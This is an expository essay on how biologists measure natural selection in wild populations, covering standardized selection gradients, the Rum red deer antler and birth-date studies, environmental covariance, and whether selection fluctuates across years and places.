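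A mean-standardized gradient can exceed 1 without any statistical or methodological problem, although Kingsolver and colleagues stated in their 2012 review that such values must by definition come from one. Hereford and colleagues had already pointed out that fitness can rise very steeply around a threshold, for example where animals below a certain size die and those above it live. *Standardizing selection strengths to study selection in the wild* (Matsumura, Arlinghaus and Dieckmann, 2012) makes the same point in defending the mean-based scale. Gradients above 1 can also occur without a threshold. If a fish's egg output rises in proportion to its volume, and so to the cube of its length, a fish 1 percent longer lays about 3 percent more eggs, and the gradient for length is close to 3.

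On this scale, the gradient also depends on how a researcher measures size. Weighing the fish in the same example, instead of measuring their length, would give a gradient close to 1 for the same selection. *Measurement and Meaning in Biology* notes that biologists often treat length and weight as interchangeable measures of size, so the choice between them can be arbitrary. The gradient per SD is nearly the same for both. If length varies by 5 percent around its average, weight varies by about 15 percent, and both gradients come to 0.15 per SD.

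Some traits have no usable average. If the average laying date is April 20 and each day's delay lowers relative fitness by 0.01, the gradient is −1.1 when the researcher counts days from the start of January and −0.2 when the count starts in April. The scale cannot be used for calendar dates, or for composite scores such as those the Grants used for their finches, because their zero point is arbitrary. Proportions are also a problem. If insects damage 10 percent of a plant's leaf area on average, the undamaged share averages 90 percent, and its mean-standardized gradient is nine times as large as the one for the damaged share, even though both describe the same thing. Matsumura and colleagues discuss this difficulty and credit the point to a 2005 paper by John Stinchcombe.

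### Converting between the scales

To convert a gradient, one needs only the coefficient of variation (CV), the trait's standard deviation divided by its average:

mean-standardized gradient = gradient per SD ÷ CV.

The table converts two gradients, the 2001 survey's median of 0.16 and a smaller value of 0.06.

| SD as a share of the average | 0.06 per SD becomes | 0.16 per SD becomes |
|---|---|---|
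| 10% | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.32 |

The survey's "modest" median can thus be well above the benchmark of 1 or far below it, depending on how much individuals vary. Body measurements often vary little. In the 1977 drought, a differential of 0.60 SD in beak depth corresponded to about a 5 percent increase in the average, so the SD was about 8 percent of the average. The mean-standardized equivalent of 0.60 is roughly 7. Even 0.03 SD, the low end of the Grants' medians over 30 years, would be nearly 0.4 for a trait that varies as little as beak depth.

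### What the 38 studies showed

Hereford and colleagues searched seven journals from 1984 to 2003 and checked every study on the 2001 survey's list. Only 38 studies met their criteria and gave the averages and standard deviations needed for the conversion. These studies supplied 340 multivariate estimates, from regressions on at least two traits, and 240 estimates for traits analyzed one at a time. The researchers also discarded 15 estimates that must have contained calculation errors, because they implied an impossible correlation, above 1, between trait and fitness.

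The median absolute value of the multivariate gradients was 0.54, about half as strong as selection on fitness itself. A quarter of them exceeded 1.34, and the largest was 25. Single-trait estimates had a much higher median of 1.45, but this mostly reflected which studies reported them. For traits with both kinds of estimate, the medians were nearly equal, at 1.00 and 1.06.

Taking absolute values makes sampling error look like selection, so Hereford and colleagues subtracted an estimate of this inflation wherever a study reported standard errors. In this subset, the median multivariate gradient fell from 0.50 to 0.31. (Their discussion gives 0.28, which is the corrected median for morphological traits in their results.) They acknowledge that the correction is incomplete, but sampling error cannot easily explain the highest values, since a quarter of the corrected gradients exceeded 1.04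 and many estimates from the largest samples were above 1.

Measured per SD, the sample's median was 0.09 before correction and 0.06 after it, well below the 0.16 of the 2001 survey, so the sample did not consist of unusually strong cases. The multivariate estimates also ranked in much the same order on both scales, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The surveys differed mainly in what counted as strong selection, and much less in which traits were under stronger selection.

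### Differences in fitness within a population

Hereford and colleagues argued that selection could look strong even on the SD scale. Individuals in a population of modest size typically range from at least two SDs below the average to at least two above it. With a gradient of 0.06, relative fitness goes from 0.88 at one end of a four-SD range to 1.12 at the other. This one trait makes the least favored individuals about 20 percent less fit than the most favored, and the population's average fitness is 11 percent below that of the most favored. With a gradient of 0.16, relative fitness goes from 0.68 to 1.32, so the least favored individuals are about half as fit as the most favored.

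These figures compare extremes. If the trait follows a bell curve, only about one individual in 20 lies more than two SDs from the average. Two individuals picked at random differ by about 1.1 SDs, so at a gradient of 0.06 their relative fitness would typically differ by about 0.07. In any one life, a chance event such as a cold night or a hawk attack can easily outweigh that small advantage. "Strong" reasonably describes the contrast between extremes, but most pairs of competitors are much more alike.

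### Too much selection for too many traits

Hereford and colleagues did not believe their results were typical. The studies measured 3.5 traits on average, and an animal has far more. The researchers wrote that if the measured traits were a random sample, it would be hard to see how a population could sustain selection this strong on even 50 traits.

A simple calculation illustrates the problem, though it exaggerates it. Suppose 50 independent traits each have a gradient of 0.06 and their effects on fitness multiply. An individual two SDs from average in the favored direction for every trait would have 1.12 to the 50th power, or nearly 290, times the average fitness. No wild bird or mammal could reproduce at that rate. But only about 2 percent of individuals lie that far out for any one trait, and practically none would for all 50.

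A fairer test is to calculate how much of the variation in fitness the traits would account for. Each independent trait contributes the square of its gradient per SD to the variance in relative fitness. Fifty traits with gradients of exactly 0.06 would contribute only 0.18, compared with a total variance of 1 in a population where half the animals die. However, real gradients are uneven, and the large ones contribute most of the sum. If the gradients follow the exponential pattern of the 2001 survey with a median of 0.06, 50 traits would contribute about 0.75, leaving a quarter of the variation for everything else, including luck. With a median of 0.16, nine or ten traits would account for all of it. The corrected figures therefore reduce the puzzle but don't resolve it, since even 50 is a low count of an animal's traits.

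### Six possible explanations

Hereford and colleagues listed six explanations, which can all be partly true. Two concern what biologists choose to study. Researchers may prefer populations in which they expect strong selection, or traits such as showy ornaments that suggest it. Hereford and colleagues found no significant difference in the strength of selection when a paper had stated such an expectation in advance, but most papers stated no expectation. Later data show that the choice of traits remained far from random. Of the 2,819 directional gradients available to Kingsolver and Diamond (2011) in *Phenotypic Selection in Natural Populations: What Limits Directional Selection?*, only 29 concerned behavior. This makes a bias toward strongly selected traits plausible but does not show how large it is.

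The third explanation is publication bias. Hereford and colleagues thought it a limited problem in their sample because most estimates came from studies of many traits or populations, whose publication depends less on any one result. Simulations by Hersch and Phillips weaken that argument, because they produced a large bias even in studies of five traits. Together with the signs of bias in the real estimates, the simulations give this explanation reasonable support, though nobody has established the size of the effect.

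Another possibility is that animals have few independent traits. If selection acted only on overall size, leg length, wing length and skull width would each appear to be under selection, and counting them separately would count the same selection several times. Measuring more traits together should then divide the effect among them and lower the typical gradient. Hereford and colleagues found no such decline among the multivariate studies. The correlation between the number of traits and the strength of selection was slightly positive but not significant.

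Kingsolver and Diamond's comparison of differentials with gradients also gives little support to the idea that a few underlying traits are responsible for most selection. If they were, a trait's differential, which includes selection on correlated traits, should usually be well above its gradient, which measures only direct selection. Across 806 pairs of estimates for traits other than body size, the two were about equal. For body size, total selection was only about 30 percent as strong as direct selection, so selection on correlated traits offset much of the direct selection. This evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because researchers tend to avoid measuring closely correlated traits together.

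The fifth explanation is environmental confounding, as when a good territory makes an animal both large and fertile. Experiments with plants indicate that the resulting bias can be substantial.

The last explanation is that nearly all the studies measured selection through a single component of fitness. A trait may strongly affect this year's egg count even though egg count has only a small effect on total fitness. On the mean-standardized scale, the two effects multiply. Hereford and colleagues took the second effect from a review of bird populations, in which a 1 percent rise in fecundity typically raised population growth by about 0.25 percent. Multiplying by 0.25 reduces their corrected median for selection through fecundity from 0.23 to 0.06. For survival, the median is 0.57 and the multiplier is 0.6, which gives 0.34 (the paper prints approximately 0.40). After this adjustment, selection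 looks weak through fecundity but still fairly strong through survival.

The components could also oppose each other, for instance if large size helped an animal mate but shortened its life. Kingsolver and Diamond tested this with 304 pairs of gradients for selection on the same trait through two components. The two gradients had the same sign in 57 percent of cases, slightly more often than expected by chance, and nearly canceled in only 2 percent. In the few studies that measured total fitness, the median gradient per SD was 0.26, compared with 0.08 for survival and 0.19 for fecundity. If opposing components usually canceled, selection through total fitness should have been weaker than selection through its parts.

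Those results are evidence against widespread trade-offs but don't rule them out. Only 57 estimates covered total fitness, and the analysis did not correct for sampling error. A rich territory can also improve both survival and fecundity and so hide a trade-off between them, as Kingsolver and Diamond acknowledge. On present evidence, selective study and publication, environmental confounding and the fact that each component is only part of total fitness explain the excess better than trade-offs or a shortage of independent traits. Biologists can avoid the counting problem by measuring variation in fitness itself, which includes selection on every trait.

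### What "weak" and "strong" mean on each scale

Kingsolver and Diamond kept the SD scale for practical reasons. The mean-based scale would have excluded traits such as breeding dates, and most published studies lacked the data for the conversion. In 2012, Kingsolver and colleagues added the more basic criticism that very large mean-standardized gradients consistently occur in traits with small CVs. They saw no obvious biological reason for this, so they considered the large values misleading. But arithmetic alone can produce the pattern, because the mean-standardized gradient is the gradient per SD divided by the CV. It will be large for traits with small CVs unless their gradients per SD are correspondingly small.

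Matsumura and colleagues defend the mean-based scale by comparing zebrafish, which average 5 centimeters in length, with white sturgeon, which average 500. Suppose each extra centimeter adds 0.01 to relative fitness in both species. A zebrafish 20 percent longer than average then has a relative fitness of 1.01, and a sturgeon 20 percent longer than average has one of 2. The mean-standardized gradients, 0.05 and 5, reflect that contrast, while the raw slopes are identical. The example is persuasive as long as fish that long exist. If the SD of sturgeon length were 5 percent of the average, a fish 20 percent longer would lie four SDs out, and a population of thousands would probably not contain one.

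Strong selection on the mean-based scale means a small percentage change in a trait would change fitness by a comparable percentage or more. Hereford and colleagues suggest calling this the landscape strength of selection, after the common picture of fitness as a surface with slopes and peaks. Strong selection on the SD scale, which they call population strength, means the individuals now alive differ greatly in fitness because of the trait. A trait can have high landscape strength but low population strength if individuals hardly differ in it.

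Both scales bear on how much variation competition allows. The SD scale describes the advantage that existing individuals have over one another, and on that scale the typical measured trait makes a modest difference. The mean-based scale is more informative about a newcomer that differs from the rest by a given percentage. If a trait has a CV of 10 percent and a gradient of 0.16 per SD, an individual 5 percent below the average loses about 0.08 in relative fitness, and one 30 percent below it would lose about 0.48 if the slope stayed the same that far out. Field studies rarely include such an individual, so whether the slope stays the same is usually unknown.

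## Red deer antlers: measured selection without evolution

A heritable trait under steady directional selection should change over the generations, whether the selection is weak or strong. Among the red deer (*Cervus elaphus*) on the Isle of Rum in Scotland, antler size was heritable and positively correlated with breeding success, but it did not increase.

Biologists have followed the red deer in the north of Rum since the early 1970s, in a study area of about 12 square kilometers. They tag calves shortly after birth and record their life histories. They identify mothers by watching which hind suckles which calf, and fathers mostly from DNA, because stags take no part in rearing. According to the Rum red deer study's *Evolution and Genetics*, most males sire no calves, while a few sire dozens.

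Stags fight over hinds with their antlers, which they shed and regrow every year. Researchers collect the shed antlers and can identify a stag by their shape once he is three years old. *Genomic analysis reveals a polygenic architecture of antler morphology* (Peters, Huisman and colleagues, 2021) used 1,003 antler weights from 336 stags, averaging 650 grams.

In *Antler Size in Red Deer*, Kruuk, Slate and colleagues (2002) compared each stag's antler size with the number of calves he fathered over his life, a broader measure of fitness than most field studies have. Stags with larger antlers fathered more calves, even after correction for body size. The standardized selection gradient was 0.44, nearly three times the median of the 2001 survey, although its standard error of 0.18 means the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The heritability of antler mass was 0.33, yet antler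 size showed no evolutionary response over nearly 30 years.

Multiplying 0.33 by 0.44 gives an expected response of about 0.15 SD per generation. Only stags grow antlers, and a calf gets half its genes from its mother, so the response should be half that, or about 0.07 SD. With a generation of roughly eight years, the antlers should have grown by a little over a quarter of an SD in 30 years. The finches on Daphne changed by more than that in one generation after the 1977 drought. A few years of poor grazing could hide such a small genetic increase, so a flat average is weak evidence that the genes stayed the same. Kruuk and her colleagues also examined whether stags with genes for large antlers had more calves, for this reason.

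### How food could produce the correlation

The proposed explanation is nutrition. A well-fed stag can grow heavier antlers and is in better condition to win fights for hinds. Stags with heavier antlers then father more calves, even if the extra antler weight doesn't help them win. The calves inherit their father's genes but not his good grazing, so the next generation's antlers are no heavier.

An invented example shows how the breeder's equation, which multiplies selection by heritability, can give a wrong prediction. Suppose a herd has equal numbers of stags with each combination of genes for large or small antlers and good or poor food. The genes for large antlers add 100 grams to antler weight, good food adds 140 grams, and only food affects how many calves a stag fathers.

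| Genes | Food | Antler weight | Calves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large antlers | Good | 770 g | 6 |
| Small antlers | Good | 670 g | 6 |
| Large antlers | Poor | 630 g | 2 |
| Small antlers | Poor | 530 g | 2 |

The average stag has 650-gram antlers. Counting each stag once for every calf he fathers raises the average to 685 grams, so the selection differential is 35 grams. Genes account for a third of the variance in antler weight, so the breeder's equation predicts a genetic gain of about 12 grams. The true gain is zero, because two stags with large-antler genes father eight calves between them, the same number as two stags with small-antler genes.

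When the environment creates such an association between a trait and fitness, biologists call it an environmental covariance. Mark Rausher described this problem for selection studies in 1992. As Kingsolver and Diamond summarize his argument, a trait can correlate with fitness because local conditions influence both, or because individuals with different trait values live in different conditions. Correcting for body size in the antler study removes the effect of nutrition only to the extent that body size reflects it.

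### Separating the genetic part of selection

With a pedigree, researchers can test the explanation directly. Write an individual's trait as z = a + e, where a is its breeding value, the additive genetic contribution to the trait, and e is everything else, including food. The selection differential then splits into two parts:

cov(w, z) = cov(w, a) + cov(w, e).

The Robertson–Price identity states that the expected genetic change in the trait's average from one generation to the next is the genetic part alone:

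R = cov(w, a).

This agrees with the breeder's equation only in a special case. Suppose each unit of the trait raises relative fitness by β, whether it comes from genes or from food. The genetic part of S is then β × var(a), and the environmental part is β × var(e). The genetic share of S is var(a)/var(z), the heritability, so R = h²S. If food also raises fitness in some other way, cov(w, e) rises but cov(w, a) does not, and the breeder's equation predicts too much change.

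If antler size itself brings success, genes should contribute about 0.15 of the 0.44 gradient and the environment about 0.29. Kruuk and her colleagues found no evidence of a positive genetic correlation between antler size and fitness, and stags with higher breeding values for antler size did not have more calves. The nutrition hypothesis predicts both results. However, genetic correlations are hard to estimate when most males leave no offspring, so the 2002 result alone could not exclude a small positive correlation.

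A reanalysis, *Quantitative genetics and sexual selection of weaponry in a wild ungulate*, used each stag's annual breeding success and examined antler weight and number of points. The environmental associations with success were positive for both traits, but Peters and her colleagues reported that the genetic gradient was indistinguishable from zero for weight and negative for the number of points.

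Nutrition alone can't explain the negative value. If it were the only cause, genes for more points would be neutral, but here they seem to reduce fitness. They could do so through another trait that the same genes affect. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) explain that the genetic covariance with fitness includes selection on every genetically correlated trait, measured or not, so it predicts the evolutionary response without showing which trait selection acts on. Large antlers might therefore still help a stag in a fight while the genes for them reduce his fitness, or that of his relatives, in some other way.

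Genes that help stags can spread slowly or not at all if they lower the fitness of daughters. Foerster (2007) reported that Rum stags with relatively high fitness fathered daughters with relatively low fitness, because the genetic correlation between male and female fitness was negative. The finding concerns fitness as a whole, so it does not establish that antler genes are responsible.

A shortage of genetic variation is a much less likely explanation. Peters and her colleagues searched more than 38,000 genetic markers and found that antler traits are heritable and depend on many genes. Almost all of the ten traits they examined had positive genetic correlations with one another. The researchers think the large number of genes helps to maintain variation, because mutations in many parts of the genome can affect the antlers.

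Competition seems to allow more genetic variation in antler size than the selection gradient implies. The genetic analyses suggest that a lineage with genes for small antlers has little or no disadvantage, since the stags who do badly are mainly the underfed ones. Taken at face value, the gradient of 0.44 would mean a severe handicap for such a lineage, because a stag with antlers one SD below average would have a relative fitness of 0.56. In *When environmental variation short-circuits natural selection*, Kruuk, Merilä and Sheldon concluded from two further papers that environmental covariance can frequently lead researchers to overestimate selection.

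Research on the same herd gives a more general reason to expect this. In *Heritability of fitness in a wild mammal population*, Kruuk, Clutton-Brock and colleagues (2000) found that the more closely a trait was associated with fitness, the less heritable it tended to be. A trait's genetic covariance with fitness can't be larger than the trait's genetic SD multiplied by the genetic SD of fitness. If most differences in breeding success come from food, weather and luck, no trait can have a large genetic covariance with breeding success, however steep the measured selection gradient.

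### Birth dates in the same herd

Hinds on Rum now give birth earlier than they did in the 1970s. Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues (2019), in *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date*, analyzed 3,384 births by 740 hinds between 1972 and 2016. Hinds that calved earlier had more offspring over their lives, with a selection differential of −1.37 days per generation. The heritability of birth date was only 0.17, about half that of antler mass, so the breeder's equation predicted a small genetic shift toward earlier births.

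The researchers estimated the actual genetic change in two ways. They calculated breeding values for each hind from her own records and those of her relatives, and looked for a trend over time. They also applied the Robertson–Price identity, which they call the secondary theorem of natural selection.

| Change over 45 years | Days | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Observed average birth date | −12.3 | −14.5 to −10.1 |
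| Prediction of the breeder's equation | −1.45 | −3.01 to −0.60 |
| Genetic change from breeding values | −2.1 | −4.5 to 0.7 |
| Genetic change from covariance with fitness | −4.9 | −10.6 to −0.7 |

The prediction agrees reasonably well with the genetic estimates, but comparing it only with the observed advance of 12.3 days would make the breeder's equation seem wrong by a factor of eight. Warmer weather around the previous mating season accounted for about 1.4 days of the advance, and changes in the hinds' ages and reproductive histories accounted for another 0.9. About five days remain unexplained, though the hinds' responses to other aspects of the weather probably account for some of them.

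The evidence for evolution is fairly good but not conclusive. The trend in breeding values has a 7 percent probability of being zero or in the wrong direction, and chance genetic changes produced an advance at least as large in 9 percent of simulations. The covariance method gives a clearer result, but it assumes that lifetime success is smoothly distributed, which does not fit a herd where many females leave no calves. Both methods also use the same deer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

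Adding the calves' birth weight, a second trait under selection, barely changed the prediction. The hinds' cause of death mattered more. Selection among hinds that died naturally was predicted to make births 2.0 days earlier over the study period, while selection among those shot when they wandered outside the study area was predicted to make births 0.1 days later. Culling may therefore have slowed the evolution of earlier births.

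### How often selection fails to add up to change

Nobody can say what proportion of measured selection leads to evolution, because few studies have tested for genetic change. Merilä and Hendry (2014), in *Climate change, adaptation, and phenotypic plasticity*, concluded that evidence of genetic adaptation to climate change existed in some systems but was still relatively scarce. Predicted and observed responses often matched poorly. They also warned against attributing a change to plasticity, the direct response of individuals to their conditions, merely because no one has shown that it is genetic, since often no one has tested for this.

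Five years later, Bonnet and his colleagues knew of only three studies of wild vertebrates that properly accounted for uncertainty in breeding values and found genetic change in line with selection under a changing climate. The traits were plumage color in collared flycatchers and body size in Siberian jays and snow voles. *Explaining stasis* noted that the few earlier cases where the response matched expectation covered only one generation. The finches' response to the 1977 drought is a case of this kind.

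Red-billed gulls in New Zealand show how a trait can change without evolving. Teplitsky, Mills and colleagues (2008), in *Bergmann's rule and climate change revisited*, used records of individually marked gulls from 1958 to 2004. The birds became lighter as temperatures rose, which fits Bergmann's rule that warm-blooded animals tend to be smaller in warmer climates. The gulls' breeding values showed no genetic change, although many biologists had interpreted similar declines as evolution. Merilä and Hendry attribute the weight loss to environmental stress. Romano, Ambrosini and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking body size under climate warming*, studied almost 9,000 barn swallows in Italy and likewise found that the birds were shrinking without selection for smaller individuals.

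Environmental covariance may explain why a trait under measured selection does not evolve, but other possible explanations include trade-offs between fitness components and selection on correlated traits. Kingsolver and Diamond drew on 4,651 estimates from 143 studies and found little sign that either of these two cancels much selection, apart from the effect of correlated traits on body size.

But these comparisons can't rule out a genetic trade-off, because they use only the animals' traits and success. On Rum, the environmental associations with success were positive, while the genetic one for antler points was negative. Their sum is positive selection, with no sign of a trade-off. Field studies also miss selection that happens before a trait appears. Calves that die in their first winter never grow antlers or give birth, and if their genes differed from the survivors' in a relevant way,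 the measured selection will be wrong and may have the wrong sign.

The largest puzzle that environmental covariance could solve concerns body size. Of the 363 gradients for size in Kingsolver and Diamond's collection, 70 percent favored larger individuals, although the curvature estimates suggested that some populations were already close to their best size. Kingsolver and Diamond suspect that large animals develop more slowly or breed later, but they had too few studies with both measurements to test this. Good feeding conditions could produce the same consistent selection for size even if being large had no disadvantage, and without making the next generation larger. Distinguishing between these explanations requires studies that separate genetic from environmental differences.

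### Testing gradients without a pedigree

Most field studies have no pedigree, but many measure the same individuals repeatedly. In a recent preprint, *The use of multi-response models to improve inferences about natural selection*, Dobson, Pick and colleagues propose using these measurements to look for confounding. They divide the variation in a trait into lasting differences between individuals, differences between years, and changes within an individual's life, and estimate a separate selection gradient for each. The ordinary selection gradient is an average of these three gradients, weighted by each component's share of the trait's variation.

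If the trait itself causes success, an extra unit of it should have the same effect wherever it comes from, so the three gradients should be equal. But if animals are larger and more fertile in good years, while large animals do no better than small ones within any one year, the gradient between years will be positive and the others close to zero, and the difference between the gradients reveals the confounding.

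Equal gradients between and within individuals are weaker evidence than unequal ones. Food could produce positive gradients at both levels by affecting a stag's antlers and his success, both over his lifetime and from one year to the next. Measurement error can also make the gradient within individuals too small even when the trait matters. Using a pedigree is still the stronger test, because separating genetic from environmental differences removes most of the effect of nutrition.

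Competition complicates the comparison further. Dobson and her colleagues distinguish hard selection, where an individual's success depends only on its own trait, from soft selection, where it depends on how that trait compares with its neighbors'. Contests for mates are plausibly soft selection. If every stag on Rum grew antlers 10 percent heavier, the hinds would not bear more calves, and the same number of stags would lose. The gradient between years would then be zero, even if the stag with heavier antlers won every fight.

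Under soft selection, combining several years in one regression makes selection look too weak. If the gradient within each year is 0.40 and a quarter of the trait's variation lies between years, the combined gradient is 0.30. Nutrition causes the opposite error, so the two can partly cancel in the same study. Researchers can correct the underestimate by removing the differences between years before estimating the gradient.

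## Whether selection changes from year to year: one database analyzed twice

The 1977 drought on Daphne favored large finches, and the dry years after the El Niño favored small ones. How often selection reverses affects how much variation competition leaves in a population. A rare lineage with a constant relative fitness of 0.84 loses more than 80 percent of its share of the population in ten generations, but only about 12 percent if its relative fitness alternates between 0.84 and 1.16.

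Fluctuating selection is selection whose strength, direction or form changes over time. It is hard to confirm because estimates of selection differ from year to year even when selection stays the same.

### Eighty-nine studies repeated over time

Siepielski, DiBattista and Carlson (2009), in *It's about time*, assembled studies that had measured selection in the same wild population in two or more years. Their database held 5,519 estimates from 89 studies, mostly of vertebrates and of morphological traits. It included gradients and differentials, and measures of both directional selection and curvature. They could calculate the average, SD and number of sign changes in the yearly estimates for each trait, and so compare how much selection seemed to vary in strength and how often it seemed to reverse.

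They concluded that the strength of selection often varied considerably between years and that its direction changed frequently. Changes in form, such as from directional to stabilizing selection, were probably also common but harder to quantify. They warned that sampling error might bias the estimated variation in strength.

A few months earlier, they had instead called reversals infrequent. Carlson, Siepielski and DiBattista (2009) presented *It's about time* at a conference in August 2009, using a smaller version of the database with 3,310 estimates from 77 studies. The summary doesn't include their criterion for counting reversals, which could make a large difference. A study with a typical sample has only about a 28 percent chance of detecting selection of average strength, so if such selection truly reversed between two years, both estimates would be significant in only about 8 percent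 of cases. Requiring significance would therefore miss most real reversals, while counting every change of sign would include many that are due to chance.

Bell (2010) also argued in *Fluctuating selection* that selection often reverses. In most of the long-term records he reviewed, the standard deviation of selection over time was larger than its average strength. Removing sampling error did not change the result for *Daphnia*, a genus of water fleas, but he considered sampling error a serious concern in other cases. He suspected that researchers who find consistent selection tend not to emphasize it.

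### Subtracting the sampling error

Suppose the true gradient for a trait is 0.1 every year and each yearly estimate has a standard error of 0.1. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 16 percent of the estimates will be negative by chance. Estimates from two randomly chosen years will have opposite signs 27 percent of the time, and a ten-year study has an 82 percent chance of at least one apparent reversal. The SD of the estimates will be about as large as their average, which is close to the pattern that Bell took as a sign of frequent reversals.

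The remedy is the subtraction that Morrissey later used in his 2016 meta-analysis, applied here to differences between years:

variance of the estimates = variance of the true gradients + sampling variance.

Subtracting the sampling variance, which is the average of the squared standard errors, from the observed variance leaves the variance due to real change. The table shows what would happen if the true gradient averaged 0.1 but varied from year to year by different amounts, with each estimate again having a standard error of 0.1.

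| SD of the true gradient between years | Variance of the estimates | Share due to sampling error | Years in which selection truly reverses | Years in which the estimate is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 100% | 0% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 0.0125 | 80% | 2% | 19% |
| 0.10 | 0.0200 | 50% | 16% | 24% |

From the top row to the bottom row, true reversals rise from none to about one year in six, but apparent reversals rise only from 16 to 24 percent. The variance of the estimates doubles, so it is a better guide than their signs to whether selection changes from year to year.

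This method is unreliable for a single short study. If selection is constant, estimates from five years of data have an expected variance of 0.010, but chance alone could easily produce a variance anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.028. Subtracting 0.010 could then suggest that selection varied considerably, or give a negative variance, which is impossible. Researchers therefore combine many studies in one model.

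Morrissey and Hadfield (2012) reanalyzed part of the 2009 database in *Directional selection in temporally replicated studies is remarkably consistent*. Their model separated lasting differences in selection between traits, changes over time in selection on the same trait, and sampling error. Sampling error alone could account for about 90 percent of the variation over time in the estimated gradients. They concluded that directional selection was "remarkably constant over time, both in magnitude and direction."

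Morrissey and Hadfield also noticed that the studies with the strongest apparent evidence of variation tended to have the least reliable estimates, as Rodríguez-Muñoz, Hopwood and colleagues (2025) recount in *Fluctuating selection among years in a wild insect*. Sampling error would produce this pattern. Morrissey and Hadfield still suspected that fluctuation could matter, and thought there were good reasons why it might not appear in the available data.

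The two teams' figures differ less than their conclusions do. Siepielski, DiBattista and Carlson had themselves estimated how much of the variation was sampling error, and their averages ranged from 63 to 92 percent for the different measures of selection. Their database therefore contained some real variation, but the number of sign changes was poor evidence of how often selection reverses.

Sampling error also complicates a follow-up from Siepielski's group, *Differences in the temporal dynamics of phenotypic selection among fitness components* (2011). Across 3,978 estimates, selection through mating success and fecundity was stronger than selection through survival and varied less in direction. Sampling error would produce some of this difference in direction even if selection never changed. With a standard error of 0.1, a constant gradient of 0.09 (the 2001 survey's median for survival)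 would be estimated with the wrong sign in 18 percent of years, compared with 4 percent for a gradient of 0.18 (the median for mating success). Standard errors for mating success are often larger, which would narrow the gap.

### How much reversal a consistent record allows

Morrissey and Hadfield summarized their result with an index of consistency. The index is the variance between traits divided by the sum of that variance and the variance within traits over time, excluding sampling error. An index of 100 percent means that selection on each trait never changes. Their values typically exceeded 85 percent.

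Selection can still reverse direction when the index is 85 percent. If the long-term gradients of different traits follow a bell curve around zero, selection would oppose its usual direction in about 13 percent of years, mostly for traits under weak selection. The true direction of selection would differ between two randomly chosen years in 18 percent of cases. If sampling error makes up 90 percent of the variation in the estimates over time, the estimated direction would differ in about 38 percent of cases. Estimates in the same database can therefore change sign often even when selection is fairly consistent.

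Siepielski and Carlson retreated considerably from the 2009 conclusion when they responded to the reanalysis in a 2012 review with Kingsolver and Diamond. The four accepted that sampling error accounted for much of the variation over time. They also agreed there was little evidence that selection changed direction in most natural populations, despite clear exceptions such as Darwin's finches.

But they disputed the interpretation of the index, because it increases whenever a collection includes more varied traits, species or sites. Even the direction in which a trait is measured can change it. Suppose every trait in a collection has an average gradient of 0.1, with a real SD of 0.1 between years. The traits' averages don't differ, so the index is zero. If researchers measure half of the traits the other way round, for example as development time instead of development rate, half of the averages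 become −0.1 and the index rises to 50 percent, even though selection on the animals hasn't changed.

The criticism gives good reason to distrust the phrase "remarkably constant," but it does not support the claim that reversals are frequent. The estimate that sampling error accounts for 90 percent of the variation over time concerns changes within traits, so a more varied collection of traits would not inflate it in the same way.

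Evolution depends on the sum of selection over the years, which occasional reversals may hardly affect. If a trait's yearly differentials are 0.25, 0.10, −0.05, 0.15 and 0.05, they sum to 0.50. If the third were 0.05 instead of −0.05, the sum would be 0.60. Kingsolver and Diamond calculated such sums for the populations in their 2011 analysis and found that reversals made little difference to the total in most of them.

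Real changes in the strength of selection can affect evolution even when its direction stays the same, if heritability changes too. Kingsolver and colleagues describe two opposite cases. In Soay sheep, harsh conditions bring strong selection on birth weight but little genetic variation in it, while good conditions bring weak selection and ample genetic variation. In great tits, selection and genetic variation both increase in warmer springs. As an invented example of the sheep pattern, suppose half of all generations have a selection differential of 0.4 SD and a heritability of 0.1, and the other half have a differential of 0.1 SD and a heritability of 0.4. The trait changes by 0.04 SD in each generation, whereas multiplying the average differential by the average heritability would predict about 0.06 SD.

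### Differences between places

Selection could also differ between populations of the same species. If it favored large animals in one valley and small ones in the next, the species would keep both sizes. Siepielski, Gotanda and colleagues (2012) reported at a conference, in *The spatial dynamics of phenotypic selection in the wild*, that selection typically varied more between populations than between years within a population.

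Siepielski, Gotanda and colleagues (2013) were more cautious in their published analysis, *The spatial patterns of directional phenotypic selection*. They used 3,937 estimates from 60 studies and found that variation between places was comparable to variation between years. Selection differed between populations mainly in strength, and differed in direction mostly where it was weak. In a blog post about the paper, one co-author wrote that real differences between populations made up about 12 percent of the observed variation in selection.

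The comparison between places and years is rough. Studies most often covered just two populations, and researchers sometimes picked them because they expected a contrast, which would make places look more different than they usually are. Also, the 12 percent for places is a share of a different total from the roughly 10 percent that Morrissey and Hadfield's analysis leaves for real change between years. Halving the sampling variance would raise both shares even if selection stayed the same.

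The co-author also described how selection could differ in strength even if every population had the same best trait value. Directional selection would be stronger in a population whose average is far from that value than in one whose average is close to it. Measured differences in selection between places therefore don't necessarily mean that the best trait value differs between them.

### Rainfall and temperature

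If part of the variation is real, something in the environment should help predict it. In *Precipitation drives global variation in natural selection*, Siepielski, Morrissey and colleagues (2017) matched selection estimates from 168 studies to climate records for the same places and years. Studies that repeated measurements over time covered an average of 5.2 years, and those that compared places covered an average of 4.6 populations.

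After allowing for sampling error, the researchers estimated how much of the variation in selection within studies each climate measure could explain. Average rainfall, maximum rainfall and the variability of rainfall over the year were each associated with 20 to 40 percent of the variation. The North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure that influences weather around the North Atlantic, was associated with 10 to 30 percent of the variation between years. Temperature and an index of El Niño conditions each explained almost none, although the wet El Niño season of 1982–83 had led to a reversal of selection on Daphne. Few studies of selection come from equatorial regions, where El Niño has its greatest effect.

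These percentages refer to real variation, which is a small part of the scatter in published estimates. If only 10 to 12 percent of the scatter is real, rainfall would account for about 2 to 5 percent of the total scatter. A year's rainfall would therefore be of very little use in predicting the next published gradient.

The title's claim that precipitation "drives" selection is stronger than the evidence, which is correlational. The different measures of rainfall are also correlated with one another, and the researchers acknowledge that their estimates were imprecise and that they could not attribute a direct effect to any single climate factor. A proportion of variance can't fall below zero, so imprecise estimates of it tend to be too high. The near-zero results for temperature offer some reassurance, because they show that the model did not produce an effect for every climate factor. Rain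 plausibly affects selection by changing the food supply over a whole season, as it did for the finches. The data did not suggest that short dry spells were a major cause.

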